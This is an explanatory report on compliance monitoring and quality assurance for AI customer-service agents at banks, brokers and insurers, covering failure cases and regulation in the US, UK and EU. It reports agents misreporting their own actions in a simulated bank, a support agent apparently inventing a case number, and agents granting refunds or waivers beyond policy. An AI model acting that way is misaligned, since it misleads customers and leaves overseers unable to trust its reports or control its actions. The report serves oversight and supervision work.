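# Compliance monitoring and quality assurance for customer-facing AI agents in regulated firms

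## What does it mean to supervise an AI agent that serves customers?

A customer-facing AI agent is software that runs on a language model, converses with customers and can use tools, for example to look up an account or issue a refund. Banks, brokers, insurers and health plans have begun to use such agents for work that call-centre staff used to do. The regulated company that deploys the agent (the firm) is responsible for what the agent tells people and does to their accounts, even if an outside vendor supplied most of the software. Supervising the agent means checking whether it follows the law and the firm's *operating policy*, and correcting it when it does not. The operating policy is the set of written rules that the firm draws from the law and its own procedures. A *violation* is any statement, action or omission by the agent that breaks the law or the policy.

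Nobody has an exact count of these agents. The closest is the survey of 352 financial firms behind the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), which Digital Today (2026) dates to between October 2025 and January 2026. Of these firms, 29% were piloting "agentic" AI, meaning systems that pursue a goal through several steps and call tools on the way, and another 23% had gone beyond a pilot, for a total of 52%. Adoption of AI-powered customer support was 74%, the highest figure for any front-office use, but the counts behind the centre's chart put full deployment at only about 27%. Mills (2026), in *AI and the future of retail financial services*, the "Mills Review" for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), cites the same survey and adds that most agentic deployment remains limited in scope and under human oversight.

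The share of firms with an agent talking to customers is probably lower than either 52% or 74%. A firm may run agentic AI only in its software team and count an older chatbot as AI-powered support. Fintechs also made up 203 of the 352 firms, and the Cambridge researchers suspect that respondents were often the people championing AI inside their companies. In December 2025, NatWest, Lloyds and Starling were still preparing their first trials with retail customers, according to Reuters' *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025).

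### The parts of an agent

The language model produces the text, and most firms do not build it. In the Cambridge survey, 63% ran their own workflows on an outside company's model. When a customer writes, ordinary software around the model assembles a package of text (the firm's instructions, the conversation so far, any documents it has looked up) and passes it to the model. The model returns either a message to the customer or a request to use a tool, such as "waive fee on account X". The software executes the request, adds the result to the package and calls the model again, until the model returns a message. The step-by-step technical record of this process is the *trace*.

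*Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner et al., 2026) describes an agent at NatWest that talks to customers about suspected fraud, scams and disputed payments and routes them to the right team. Its instructions are written in plain prose and have four parts: a role, standards of behaviour, a workflow for questioning the customer, and a list of prohibitions. The model gets the bank's policy from this text, without retraining. A second model checks for signs that a customer is vulnerable or wants to stop, and directs them to another channel, such as a specialist phone line. Handing a conversation or a proposed action to a human is called *escalation*.

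When the policy is too long to fit in the agent's instructions, the agent has to search for it. *τ-Knowledge* (2026), a test set built around a fictional bank, gives its agent a searchable knowledge base and a tool for transferring the customer to a human. If the agent can handle the customer's problem, one rule requires the customer to ask for a human four times before the agent may transfer them. A business might understandably want such a rule, but a distressed customer might give up after the second request.

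The software around a model can matter a good deal. In *The Harness Is the Model*, Huyut (2026) built a simulated retail bank and ran four mid-sized open models through 156 cases each, under five versions of the surrounding software. One model handled 93.6% of cases correctly when a second copy of itself reviewed every action, and 82.1% when it had to find the policy by searching. For another model, the choice of software made no detectable difference. Results from four models are only suggestive, but they give firms reason to doubt that a vendor's test score for a model is a good guide to the agent they have assembled.

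Two older technologies, scripted chatbots and AI that assists staff, resemble agents but are much easier to supervise. A scripted chatbot follows a decision tree, so a compliance officer can read every sentence it can produce before it goes live, but the script also makes it rigid. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) reports a live comparison in which a trained language-model agent had an automation rate of 80.8%, against 63.3% for a procedural bot, and needed roughly half as many messages per conversation, though average customer satisfaction was slightly lower. When AI assists staff, for instance by suggesting replies during a call, an employee reads each suggestion before the customer hears it. An agent replies to the customer directly, so employees may not see a bad answer until the customer complains.

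What the agent can do also matters, because a wrong transfer is much worse than a wrong answer about a balance. *Banking Done Right* (2025) contrasts assistants such as Bank of America's Erica, which mainly answer simple enquiries, with the agent at Malaysia's Ryt Bank, through which customers transfer money by conversation.

### The late-fee conversation

In an invented example that illustrates what follows, a borrower opens a chat with her bank's AI agent. She has lost her job, her last loan payment was nine days late, and the bank charged her a $35 late fee. She calls the fee unfair, says she wants to complain, and asks the agent to waive it.

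The bank's operating policy has four rules that apply. The agent must check identity before giving account details, offer hardship help to anyone in financial difficulty, grant at most one fee waiver a year, and log every complaint. The agent asks the customer for her date of birth and card digits, confirms who she is, and looks up the account. The bank waived a fee for her seven months ago. The agent apologises warmly, waives the $35 fee anyway, and promises that nothing about this will reach the credit bureau. But the bank reports any payment more than 30 days late, and the agent has no tool to stop this.

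| Requirement | What the agent did | Verdict | Where the evidence sits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check before account details | Checked, then looked up the account | Compliant | Trace |
| Offer of hardship help | Made no offer | Violation (omission) | Transcript |
| At most one waiver a year | Granted a second within seven months | Violation (action) | Trace and account history |
| Complaints logged | Apologised, logged nothing | Violation (omission) | Complaints register |
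| No misleading statements (a legal duty) | Promised that nothing would reach the credit bureau | Violation (statement) | Transcript, read against the bank's reporting rules |

The four violations differ greatly in seriousness. The extra waiver costs the bank $35 and does the borrower no harm. The promise could lead her to skip the next payment because she believes her credit record is safe. Without the hardship offer, she may never learn that the bank would have lowered her instalments.

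### Service quality and compliance

The borrower leaves happy. The AI agent quickly gave her what she asked for and sounded kind, and she would probably give it top marks in a survey. The conversation would count as a success by every ordinary measure of service quality.

*CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models on 120 simulated customer-service tasks in banking, insurance, healthcare and three other regulated fields, checking whether each run reached the right result and whether it followed the required process. Of 840 runs, 582 reached the right result, but only 116 of those also followed the process, so 80% of the runs that a results-only check would accept had a process failure. In banking, 94% of runs reached the right result and 6% passed both tests. In one example, an agent files a payment dispute correctly but never tells the customer, as US rules require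 in that case, that the bank also needs the claim in writing and where to send it.

The 80% figure calls for some caution because one failed checklist item of any severity fails the whole run, a language model did much of the marking (it agreed with an expert on 88% of the runs used to tune it), and newer models have since outperformed the seven in the test. Marking errors on that scale could not close a gap this wide, and neither would customer ratings, which are sparse. Only about one conversation in ten received a rating in the comparison of the procedural bot with its replacement.

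Some overseers of call centres have long made this distinction. CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare, held its call-centre contractors to three separate standards for knowledge, customer skills and adherence to the Privacy Act, so courtesy could not make up for a privacy breach. At least 90% of staff or calls had to meet each standard, or 93% for a later class of contractor.

### How call centres supervise people

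*Quality assurance* (QA) in a call centre is the systematic review of conversations against a list of criteria, the *scorecard*. A trained evaluator listens to a few recorded calls and marks each item, such as whether the representative gave the greeting, verified the account and offered a resolution. According to the trade publication Call Center Times, each item carries points and the total becomes the representative's quality score. A supervisor then coaches the representative by going through the results with them. Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*, note that the scores affect pay and promotion, and that manual review typically reaches fewer than 5% of calls.

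Firms often review only a small fraction of calls. LHCC's *Member Provider Call Audit and Quality Criteria*, a Louisiana health plan's written policy, requires 8 to 10 evaluations a month for new staff. The number drops to 5 after six months in the job and six straight months on target, and rises again after a bad month. All staff must average 90%. If an experienced representative takes 800 calls a month, five evaluations cover about 0.6% of them.

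Reviewing a handful of calls is a reasonable way to supervise a human representative. Her habits are fairly stable from week to week, so a few calls give some indication of how she handles the others. Her mistakes affect only her own calls, and she remembers odd cases and can explain what she was thinking. She also has tacit knowledge, the unwritten sense of what the job requires. Ruppert, in *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, written for the US brokerage regulator FINRA, says AI agents lack this knowledge. A person's scorecard can be short because the evaluator takes that knowledge for granted.

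### Where the method breaks

A representative who misremembers the waiver limit makes the mistake only on her own calls, but an AI agent that misreads it repeats the mistake whenever the same circumstances come up. If 20,000 borrowers a month ask about late fees and 3% of them have had a waiver within the year, that single fault leads the bank to grant 600 improper waivers a month.

Huyut's simulated bank offers evidence of this clustering. The agents had little trouble with most of its eleven groups of rules, and they handled identity checks and complaint logging correctly every time. Their failures were concentrated in the two groups that depend on counting days. For the 14-day right to withdraw from a loan, they handled only 67% to 71% of cases correctly with each of the five versions of the surrounding software. "One waiver a year" is the same type of rule. A random sample of all conversations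 could easily include no case that depends on such a date, and reviewers would then see none of these errors.

Wording creates the opposite difficulty, because the agent writes each answer afresh. Two borrowers with the same problem can get different answers, and the promise about the credit bureau might appear in one late-fee conversation out of fifty. A regulated firm may need to show why it treated one customer differently from another, as Mills points out, and variation in the model's wording is a weak explanation.

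The agent can also change overnight. If the vendor updates the model, or someone at the bank edits the instructions or replaces a document in the knowledge base, every customer then deals with a somewhat different agent. A team of 300 people doesn't change its behaviour all at once. After such a change, last month's QA scores may not apply to the agent the bank now runs. Even an unchanged agent can get worse as products and customers change, which engineers call *drift*.

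The recording also may not show what happened. In 26% of the episodes with a violation in Huyut's experiment, the agent told the customer it had not done something it had just done. Typically, it processed a loan withdrawal after the deadline, then politely explained that it could not do so because the deadline had passed. The customer's lines came from a script that presupposed a refusal, which may have inflated the figure, but however often this happens, a reviewer who sees only the conversation would mark it as a correct refusal.

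Finally, supervisors cannot coach an AI agent as they would a person, because telling it to be more careful achieves nothing unless someone changes the software. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes a deployed customer-service agent whose engineers use the trace to find the step that failed and choose the repair accordingly. If the search missed the right document, they edit the knowledge base or the way the agent phrases its searches. If a rule did not match the policy, they edit the rule. If the agent escalated wrongly, they add examples of correct hand-overs. Production traces go into review queues and replay tests, but they never change the rules automatically.

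The second waiver has at least three possible causes. The account look-up may have left out the earlier waiver, the search may have missed the policy paragraph, or the model may have received both and miscounted the months. The transcript looks the same in all three cases. Unlike a coaching session, a repair to the agent affects every later conversation at once, so a careless repair spreads as quickly as a correct one.

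### Who needs to see what

Financial firms usually divide this work among *three lines of defence*. The first is operations, the people who run the service and own its risks day to day. The second is compliance and risk management, which sets standards and checks the first line's work. The third is internal audit, which tests for the board whether the other two are doing their jobs. Mills expects AI to take on work in all three lines and argues that this calls for stronger evidence of control.

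Operations needs the trace soon. For the late-fee conversation, it needs to see within a day or so that the agent granted a waiver that the limit did not allow, find the step that failed, and know who last changed the instructions, the model or the knowledge base. It also has to find the other borrowers to whom the agent made the same promise, because each of them needs a correction.

Compliance needs a separate rate for each rule, since an average score of 90% doesn't show whether the other 10% are missed greetings or missed hardship offers. It should choose its own sample of conversations and be told about changes to the agent before they go live. It also has to know where its checking tools come from, because a team that checks the agent with the agent's own model risks missing the same errors. When Huyut had a second copy of the same model review each proposed action, violations fell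 from 9.6% to 6.4% of episodes overall, but failures on the 14-day withdrawal rule did not fall, presumably because the reviewer miscounted the days in the same way.

Internal auditors work months later, when the agent may have changed, and need to reconstruct events without relying on anyone's memory. An auditor who selects the late-fee conversation will want the version of the model and instructions that ran that day, the policy text then in force, the tool calls, any reviewer's marks, and proof that someone corrected the promise made to the borrower.

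## What goes wrong in practice, and who notices?

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book flights from Vancouver. The site's chatbot said that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but Air Canada did not give the discount after travel. Moffatt paid a little over $1,600 for two tickets, applied for the refund within the week, and exchanged emails with the airline for months. On 5 February 2023 Moffatt sent a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. Three days later a representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said that Air Canada had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot.

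The dispute went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and ordered it to pay $812.02. Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for what the chatbot told people. Rivers understood the airline to be claiming that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, called this "a remarkable submission", and held that a company is responsible for everything on its website. A small-claims ruling doesn't bind other courts, but regulators have taken the same view. New Zealand's Commerce Commission did so in November 2026 guidance, according to News Wire's *Commerce Commission AI guidance for New Zealand businesses* (2026).

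Air Canada could have caught this error just by having a reviewer open the link in the chatbot's reply, since the linked page contradicted the reply. Many other failures leave less evidence, and the table sorts them by what a monitor would need to detect them.

| Failure | Is the transcript enough? | What else the monitor needs |
|---|---|---|
| False statement about terms or rights | Only beside the true terms | Current policy text, and sometimes the account |
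| Missing disclosure | Usually | The product or event that makes the disclosure due |
| Complaint or sign of vulnerability not recognised | Often | Complaints register, payment history |
| Unauthorised action | No | Trace, account records, the agent's limits |
| Disclosure of private data | Rarely | Proof of who the customer was |
| Customer kept from a human | Partly | The same customer's later calls, and abandoned attempts |
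| Worse service for some groups | No | Many conversations, compared by group |

### False and missing statements

In April 2025, customer support for Cursor, an AI coding tool from an unregulated software company, gave a different sort of false answer. The tool had begun logging users out when they switched devices. One user wrote to customer support and got an email from "Sam", an AI agent. eWeek reported that the email described "one device per subscription" as a core security feature, but Cursor had no such policy. The user posted about the logouts on Hacker News and Reddit. Fortune reported a wave of cancellations, though the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1039* lists them only as reported.

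Air Canada's chatbot contradicted a document, so software that looks for conflicts between an agent's answers and the firm's policies could have caught its error. The same software could have missed Sam's rule, which contradicted no document. To catch an invented policy, a monitor has to check whether any document supports the agent's statement.

Even that can fail when the document is wrong. *Another AI Agent Taken Offline for Lying to a Customer* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a case at Who Gives A Crap, an unregulated company that sells toilet paper. The company emailed a subscriber that $69.50 would now buy 24 rolls, when it meant 48. When the customer questioned the increase, the AI agent confirmed it. The agent was repeating the company's own typo, so "lying" seems a harsh word. Checking the answer against the email would have missed the error, and only a check against the real price list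 would have caught it. The company said it shut the agent down immediately and sent the customer a correction.

Missing disclosures are easier to look for because the reviewer knows the required wording in advance, but it is harder to know when the agent must give them. In CXBench's payment dispute example, a reviewer would have to know that this type of dispute triggers the notice about writing to the bank. None of the public cases described here is mainly about a missing disclosure, probably because customers can't object to the omission of a disclosure they didn't know they were owed.

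Complaints can also go unrecognised. By June 2023, all ten of the largest US commercial banks used chatbots, many of them simple scripted ones. *Chatbots in consumer finance*, which the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published that month, draws on complaints from the public and warns that a scripted chatbot may recognise a dispute only if the customer uses certain words. A language model handles varied wording far better, but it can still treat "this fee is unfair" as a question about fees. A human who reads the transcript will usually spot the complaint, but must check the complaints register to see whether the agent logged it.

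Vulnerability is harder to detect. The borrower in the late-fee conversation mentioned that she had lost her job, but another borrower might not. If the only sign of trouble were three missed payments on the account, a monitor that reads only conversations would miss it.

### Actions and private data

A customer complained to the CFPB that a bank's chat service had promised to open a dispute and credit the account within 48 hours. No credit arrived. In a second chat, the customer learned that nobody had opened the dispute and was given the same promise again. By a third chat two days later, the bank still hadn't opened it. The complaint doesn't make clear whether the customer was chatting with software or a person. Either way, the first transcript would look like good service, and the bank could find the failure only by comparing the promise with its dispute records.

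In another case from outside the regulated sectors, Facebook's AI support agent did something similar in April 2026. Mitchell recounts how Daniel Bennett, who makes videos, sent dozens of messages trying to change the name on his page. When he asked whether the agent was really passing his request to a human, it said yes and gave him a case number. When he then asked whether it had made up the number to satisfy him, it replied, "Yeah, kinda."

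The agent's confession that it invented the ticket is weaker evidence than it looks, because language models often agree with leading questions. An agent might say it invented a ticket that actually exists. Meta could settle this by searching its ticket system for the number. There is still some reason to believe the confession, since agents in Huyut's simulated bank also misreported their own actions.

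Some unauthorised actions please the customer. Future Humanism, summarising a CNBC report of March 2026, describes a customer-service agent, identified by IBM, that began approving refunds outside company policy. Virtuwise's *The Quiet Catastrophe*, another summary of the report, attributes the refunds to a pursuit of positive reviews. Both accounts are second-hand and give few details, but the explanation is plausible. Like the borrower's second waiver, such refunds draw no complaints, so the firm has to check refunds against its policy to find them.

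An AI agent can expose private data to an impostor who sounds just like the real customer. Meta ran an AI support assistant that helped Instagram users recover their accounts. The Decoder reported that, because of a software fault, the system never checked whether the email address a person gave belonged to the account. Hackers used the assistant to take over other people's accounts. The breach began on 17 April 2026, came to light on 31 May and affected 20,225 people, according to Meta's official notice, cited in Gizmodo's *Meta Says Thousands of Instagram Accounts Were Breached Through Its AI Support*. The hackers could reach birth dates and direct messages, according to This Week in Security.

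Many of those conversations, read one at a time, might have looked like ordinary requests from people who had lost their passwords. The evidence was that the address in the conversation did not match the address on file. A bank whose agent can reset passwords needs to compare the two, preferably before the reset.

Some failures happen outside the conversation. The CFPB describes a 2018 attack on Ticketmaster UK in which hackers planted code on the servers of the vendor that supplied its chatbot. A reviewer could have read every chat without finding it, because the code copied what customers typed on the payments page. The attack affected 9.4 million people and exposed 60,000 payment cards.

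### Customers who never get through

When a customer asks for a human, gets another menu and gives up, the transcript just stops. Many call centres measure "containment", the share of conversations that never reach a member of staff, which counts the abandoned conversation as a success.

Complaints to the CFPB include several of these loops. One customer with a card payment due that day went in circles with a virtual assistant and expected a late fee and a mark on their credit record. Another had received a collection notice for a debt they denied owing, and the chatbot kept telling them to log in to an account they didn't have. A third never got past a screen where they couldn't type. That failure produces no transcript, so even a firm that reviews every conversation would miss it. To find such customers, the firm has to count failed attempts and link each conversation to the calls, emails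 and complaints that follow.

Newer complaints are similar. In October 2026 New York City proposed rules on customer service, and *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped* (Brinsa, 2026) retells an anonymous public comment on them. The commenter had spent more than four minutes yelling at a pharmacy's AI phone system in order to leave the information that staff needed to fill a prescription. The comment is unverified, but it is one of the few public accounts from healthcare. California has already adopted a rule. From 1 January 2027, when a customer wants a person, businesses there must try to connect them within 15 minutes or call back, according to *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (PYMNTS, 2026).

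In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs, saying a new voice bot that sorts incoming calls was reducing the number staff had to take. Staff disputed this, and the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains* describes rising call volumes, offers of overtime and team leaders answering phones. The union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal, and in August the bank kept the roles. Crozier (2025), in *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot*, quotes the bank's admission that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations".

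The bank admitted a staffing error but not that the bot had failed callers, and the union had an interest in protecting jobs. Still, phone staff had evidence that management had apparently missed or discounted. Staff who take over from an AI agent hear from the customers it couldn't help, so firms should ask those staff what the agent gets wrong.

Worse service for some groups is the hardest failure to see. The CFPB warned that chatbots fail more often for people with limited English or limited access to technology, but it gave no rates. Suppose a bank's agent offers hardship help to 60% of struggling borrowers who write fluent English and 50% of those who don't. Every transcript without an offer looks like an isolated omission, and the pattern appears only in the totals. The bank would need roughly 400 relevant conversations from each group to have a good chance of detecting a gap of that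 size. It would also need to know who belongs to which group, which is harder for disability or ethnicity than for fluency because the text usually doesn't reveal them.

### Who found the faults

Four of these cases involve a named company and a specific wrong answer from its software: Air Canada, Cursor, Who Gives A Crap and Facebook. All four became public because a customer questioned the answer, and there is no sign that any of the firms' own monitoring had caught the error first. Publicity seems to help customers get redress. Moneywise reports that a customer in a dispute with a US home-warranty company received $3,000 after a local broadcaster contacted the company.

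Klarna, a payments company and licensed bank in Sweden, comes closest to a firm reporting on itself. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, conceded that the company had given too much weight to cost when it moved customer service to AI, and that the result was "lower quality" (Fortune, 2025). But he was talking about service in general and didn't identify a particular fault.

Public cases can't establish that firms' monitoring fails. Suppose firms find 95 of every 100 faults themselves and fix them without telling anyone, while customers find the other five and post them online. The public record would contain only those five. It would look the same if firms found none and the other 95 went unnoticed. The cases show that these failures happen and that customers sometimes catch them first, but not how often. To estimate rates, a firm needs tests and samples of its own conversations.

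Journalists also prefer a good story. Mitchell's list of other blunders includes a Chipotle agent that answered coding questions, a Woolworths agent that talked about its mother, and a Virgin Money chatbot that objected to the word "virgin". Virgin Money is the only bank among them, and its chatbot's mistake was embarrassing but harmless. An agent that misstates the deadline for withdrawing from a loan would make a duller story but could do far more damage.

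The record is especially thin for the firms that matter most here. For banks, it consists largely of complaints about older chatbots and a dispute over staffing. Insurers, health providers and utilities barely appear in it. Their agents may behave well, but these firms may also have deployed fewer of them or settled complaints privately. Customers may also not realise that anything went wrong. Moffatt discovered the false answer because the airline refused the refund. The borrower who was told that nothing would reach the credit bureau might be turned down by another lender a year later and never connect the refusal with that answer.

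The cases are better evidence of how long a fault can last. Air Canada admitted its chatbot's error 89 days after the chatbot gave the answer, and the Instagram breach went undiscovered for 44 days. If 20,000 borrowers a month ask a bank's agent about late fees and one in fifty hears the false promise about the credit bureau, almost 1,200 people will have heard it after 89 days.

One customer's complaint will not necessarily help other customers with the same problem. In a complaint about Barclays, an ombudsman at the UK's Financial Ombudsman Service declined to comment on incorrect information that the customer believed other people were receiving, because the ombudsman's job was to settle the individual complaint and the FCA was responsible for regulating the bank. The same reasoning would apply if the information came from an AI agent. Unless a regulator steps in, it is up to the firm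 to look for other affected customers (a *look-back review*).

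## What do regulators require firms to test, monitor and supervise?

Most of the rules that apply to a firm's AI agent predate it. A law against misleading borrowers, for example, covers letters, phone calls and chats, whether a person or a program chose the words. FINRA (2026), the regulator of US brokerage firms, says in Regulatory Notice 26-14 that firms are responsible for what they tell the public, whether a human or AI produced it.

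That settles who is responsible for a mistake, but not how thoroughly a bank should test its agent or how many conversations it should read. The texts that address those questions differ widely in legal force. Breaking a binding rule can lead to a fine. Guidance sets out what a regulator considers sensible, and a firm may do something else if it can defend the choice. A proposal isn't binding until the regulator adopts it.

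### US brokers

FINRA Rule 3110 requires every US brokerage firm to run a supervisory system reasonably designed to achieve compliance with securities law and FINRA's own rules. The firm must write its procedures down, put a qualified manager (a "principal") in charge of each line of business, review correspondence with customers, and capture and answer written complaints. The rule doesn't mention AI. It requires a reasonable system, so one wrong answer from an agent would not by itself break it, though the answer could break the ban on misleading communications in Rule 2210. A firm that had never tested its agent, or had nobody reviewing its conversations, would find it hard to show that its system was reasonable.

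Brokers have only guidance on what "reasonable" means for an AI agent. FINRA's 2026 oversight report, published on 9 December 2025, was the first to discuss AI agents, according to Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). FINRA's *GenAI* chapter suggests testing a system's privacy, integrity, reliability and accuracy, then monitoring its prompts and responses once it is running. Monitoring may include keeping logs, tracking which version of the model ran when, and having people check regularly for errors and bias. The chapter also suggests that firms with agents consider which systems the agent can reach, where a human should oversee it, and how to track and restrict its actions.

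The wording is mild ("may wish to consider"). Ruppert's post on agents, which InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* (2026) dates to 27 January 2026, carries a disclaimer that it creates no new requirements. Firms would still be unwise to ignore either text. If an agent harms investors, an examiner asking whether the firm supervised it reasonably would naturally compare the firm's system with the precautions FINRA had already published.

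One suggestion is that if a firm relies on generative AI for supervision, its procedures may need to consider how reliable and accurate that model is. A broker that uses a language model to grade its AI agent's conversations therefore has both the agent and the grading model to test.

FINRA also found that its members mainly use generative AI to summarise documents and extract information, so its advice on agents is based on little experience of their use with customers. If FINRA keeps to last year's timetable, it will publish its 2027 report in December 2026.

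Notice 26-14, published on 9 July 2026, sets out the proposal. Rule 2210 currently classifies written messages by how many people receive them. A message to more than 25 retail customers within 30 days is a "retail communication", and a principal must generally approve it before use. Exceptions include posts in interactive online forums and messages that neither recommend nor promote anything. A message to 25 or fewer is "correspondence", which the firm can supervise more flexibly.

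FINRA's communication categories work well for a brochure, but much less well for an agent. If a broker's agent writes a fresh answer each time a customer asks about the merits of a fund, each answer is arguably correspondence with one person. But if 26 customers in a month receive much the same paragraph, that paragraph starts to look like a retail communication that a principal should have approved before anyone saw it. FINRA accepts that a chatbot's messages can fall into any of its categories, depending on their nature, and that pre-approval is hard to apply to AI, partly because of the speed and volume of messages.

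Under the proposal, each firm would decide in its written procedures which categories of retail communication need approval in advance. It would weigh the complexity of the product, whether the message makes a recommendation, whether it appears tailored to an individual, any history of problems, and the preparer's qualifications. When a program prepares the message, FINRA suggests looking instead at the qualifications of the people who supervise, validate or review the tool. A firm that didn't review everything beforehand would have to train its staff, monitor compliance with its procedures and keep evidence that it had done so. The ban on misleading statements would not change.

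Investors might not lose much if firms approved fewer communications in advance, because principals seem to approve a fair number of noncompliant ones. Between 2023 and 2025, firms filed 172,898 retail communications with FINRA after first using them. A principal has to approve a communication before the firm files it, but FINRA's staff still found 10% of these noncompliant. The figure gives some idea of what a qualified human reader misses, but it isn't an error rate for chat, because the filings are mostly marketing material and it doesn't distinguish serious faults from small ones.

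The comment period closed on 11 September 2026. Any final version must go to the Securities and Exchange Commission before it can take effect, and the existing approval requirement applies until then.

### US banks and lenders

On 17 April 2026 the three federal banking agencies replaced their guidance on *model risk*, the risk that a bank relies on a faulty model. The old guidance, known as SR 11-7 after a Federal Reserve letter of 2011, had been the standard reference for testing a model before use, validating it independently and monitoring it afterwards. The new guidance (SR 26-2 at the Federal Reserve) keeps those ideas for ordinary models. But *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the OCC, which supervises national banks, excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance is also mainly for banks with over $30 billion in assets,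 and the agencies will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it.

A bank might monitor its agent with a statistical classifier, a program that reads a conversation and estimates the probability that it contains a complaint. The classifier probably counts as a model under the guidance because it turns data into a number. The agent doesn't count as one, and neither does a language model that grades the agent's conversations. The bank would then have federal advice on validating the classifier but none on validating the agent.

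It is still sensible for banks to apply the old methods. The bulletin does not discourage this, and a bank that already has a validation team would struggle to explain why the team had not validated its agent. In April the agencies also planned to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents, "in the near future", which would collect opinions without creating any duties.

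Consumer law still applies in full. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 bans unfair, deceptive and abusive practices in consumer finance. A statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a customer who interprets it reasonably and if it concerns something material, such as a fact that would affect her choices. It is no defence that nobody at the bank meant the agent to say it. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that customers can't reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs. A small harm to many people can count as substantial, so an agent could cause substantial injury by repeating a minor mistake with many customers.

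Debt collection has more detailed rules. The Fair Debt Collection Practices Act and the CFPB's Regulation F mostly cover companies that collect debts owed to others, so they usually don't apply to a bank's AI agent collecting the bank's own loans. Some states, including California, hold lenders to similar standards. A collection agency's AI agent must disclose at the outset that it is trying to collect a debt and include a way to opt out in every email or text. It should not normally contact customers before 8 a.m. or after 9 p.m. in their time zone. More than seven calls within seven days about one debt are presumed excessive, as is a call within a week of the last phone conversation. The Federal Communications Commission ruled in February 2024 that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the law on automated calls, so a firm generally needs a customer's consent before its voice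 agent calls their mobile phone.

Ordinary software can check most of these requirements, because they depend on times, counts and fixed wording. Such checks are useful because the agents in Huyut's simulated bank failed most often on rules that required them to count days. The same Act's ban on false or misleading statements is much harder to check automatically, because doing so requires knowing what is true.

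### The United Kingdom

The UK's main rule for retail finance is the Consumer Duty, in force since July 2023, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Under the FCA's binding rules, firms must test communications before sending them, where appropriate, and monitor the outcomes that customers get. They must also look for groups of customers who fare worse than others, and act on any harm they find. In the earlier example of an agent that offers hardship help less often to borrowers with weaker English, a UK bank would have to look for the gap even if its average satisfaction score were high.

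The Senior Managers Regime also makes individual managers accountable. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities and must take "reasonable steps" to prevent breaches in the areas it covers. If a bank's AI agent misleads borrowers, the FCA can ask what the manager responsible for customer service did to prevent it.

Mills examined how well these regimes would cope as AI systems gain autonomy. He describes five levels, from a human using AI as a tool to a human only observing while AI acts within set limits. He expects the senior managers' rules to work well at the lower three levels and to come under strain at the top. One of his examples of the top level is an AI that resolves customer requests from end to end while people review QA results and complaints. The agent in the late-fee conversation broadly fits that description, and firms are already trying to build such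 agents, which are the hardest case for the regime.

The Mills review calls for firms to monitor live systems continuously for drift, declining performance and outliers, keep testing after deployment, and have controls that detect when a system leaves its expected bounds. Many firms validate a model only once, before launch, which is not enough for an agent that can change afterwards. Mills also wants the FCA to clarify what reasonable steps look like. Most of the people he consulted wanted this too, and no firm asked to change who is accountable.

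These are non-binding recommendations to the FCA's board. EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026) reports that six of the seven were part of the FCA's current work by 19 October 2026. That day, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer said in a speech, *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (Rusu, 2026), that reports of major incidents should cover significant AI failures and near misses. If the FCA required this, a bank might have to report a serious false promise that its controls blocked just in time, which would give the regulator some of the evidence that public cases cannot supply.

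On the same day, the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), a set of good and poor practices drawn from its supervision and work with firms. LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), which carries a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, lists the FCA document's three subjects: the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. The examples deal with testing results across customer groups, assigning responsibility and preparing for disruptions. According to EconoTimes, they add no new requirements.

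The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), a page specifically about agents, followed on 24 November and is addressed to technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. *FCA warning on agentic AI* (Professional Adviser, 2026) reports that obligations stay with the firm and its senior managers. Firms must also communicate transparently with customers, according to *FCA emphasises ‘consumer transparency’ in AI expectations* (O’Hanlon, 2026).

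Firms should treat this as more than advice, even though none of it is a new rule. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports warnings from lawyers that the FCA has found failings at more than 200 firms and is ready to act on them. Lawyers who advise on enforcement have some interest in predicting it. Still, the FCA could already bring a case under the Consumer Duty, and a firm whose conduct matched a published example of poor practice would be in a weak position.

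### The European Union

The EU has gone furthest in writing rules for AI itself. Its AI Act of 2024 reserves the heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems, a label that depends largely on a system's intended use. A customer-service agent is generally high-risk if a bank intends it to assess a person's creditworthiness, or if an insurer uses it to assess risk or set prices for life or health cover. An agent that judges whether a borrower can afford a new repayment plan may well fall into these categories, but one that explains late fees does not.

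The Act's high-risk class also includes systems that infer emotions from biometric data, such as the sound of a voice. A phone agent that detects distress from a customer's tone is therefore probably high-risk, while a chat agent that detects it from typed words is not. Firms that want to recognise vulnerable customers, as the UK's rules encourage, should know this before they buy voice analytics for their EU business.

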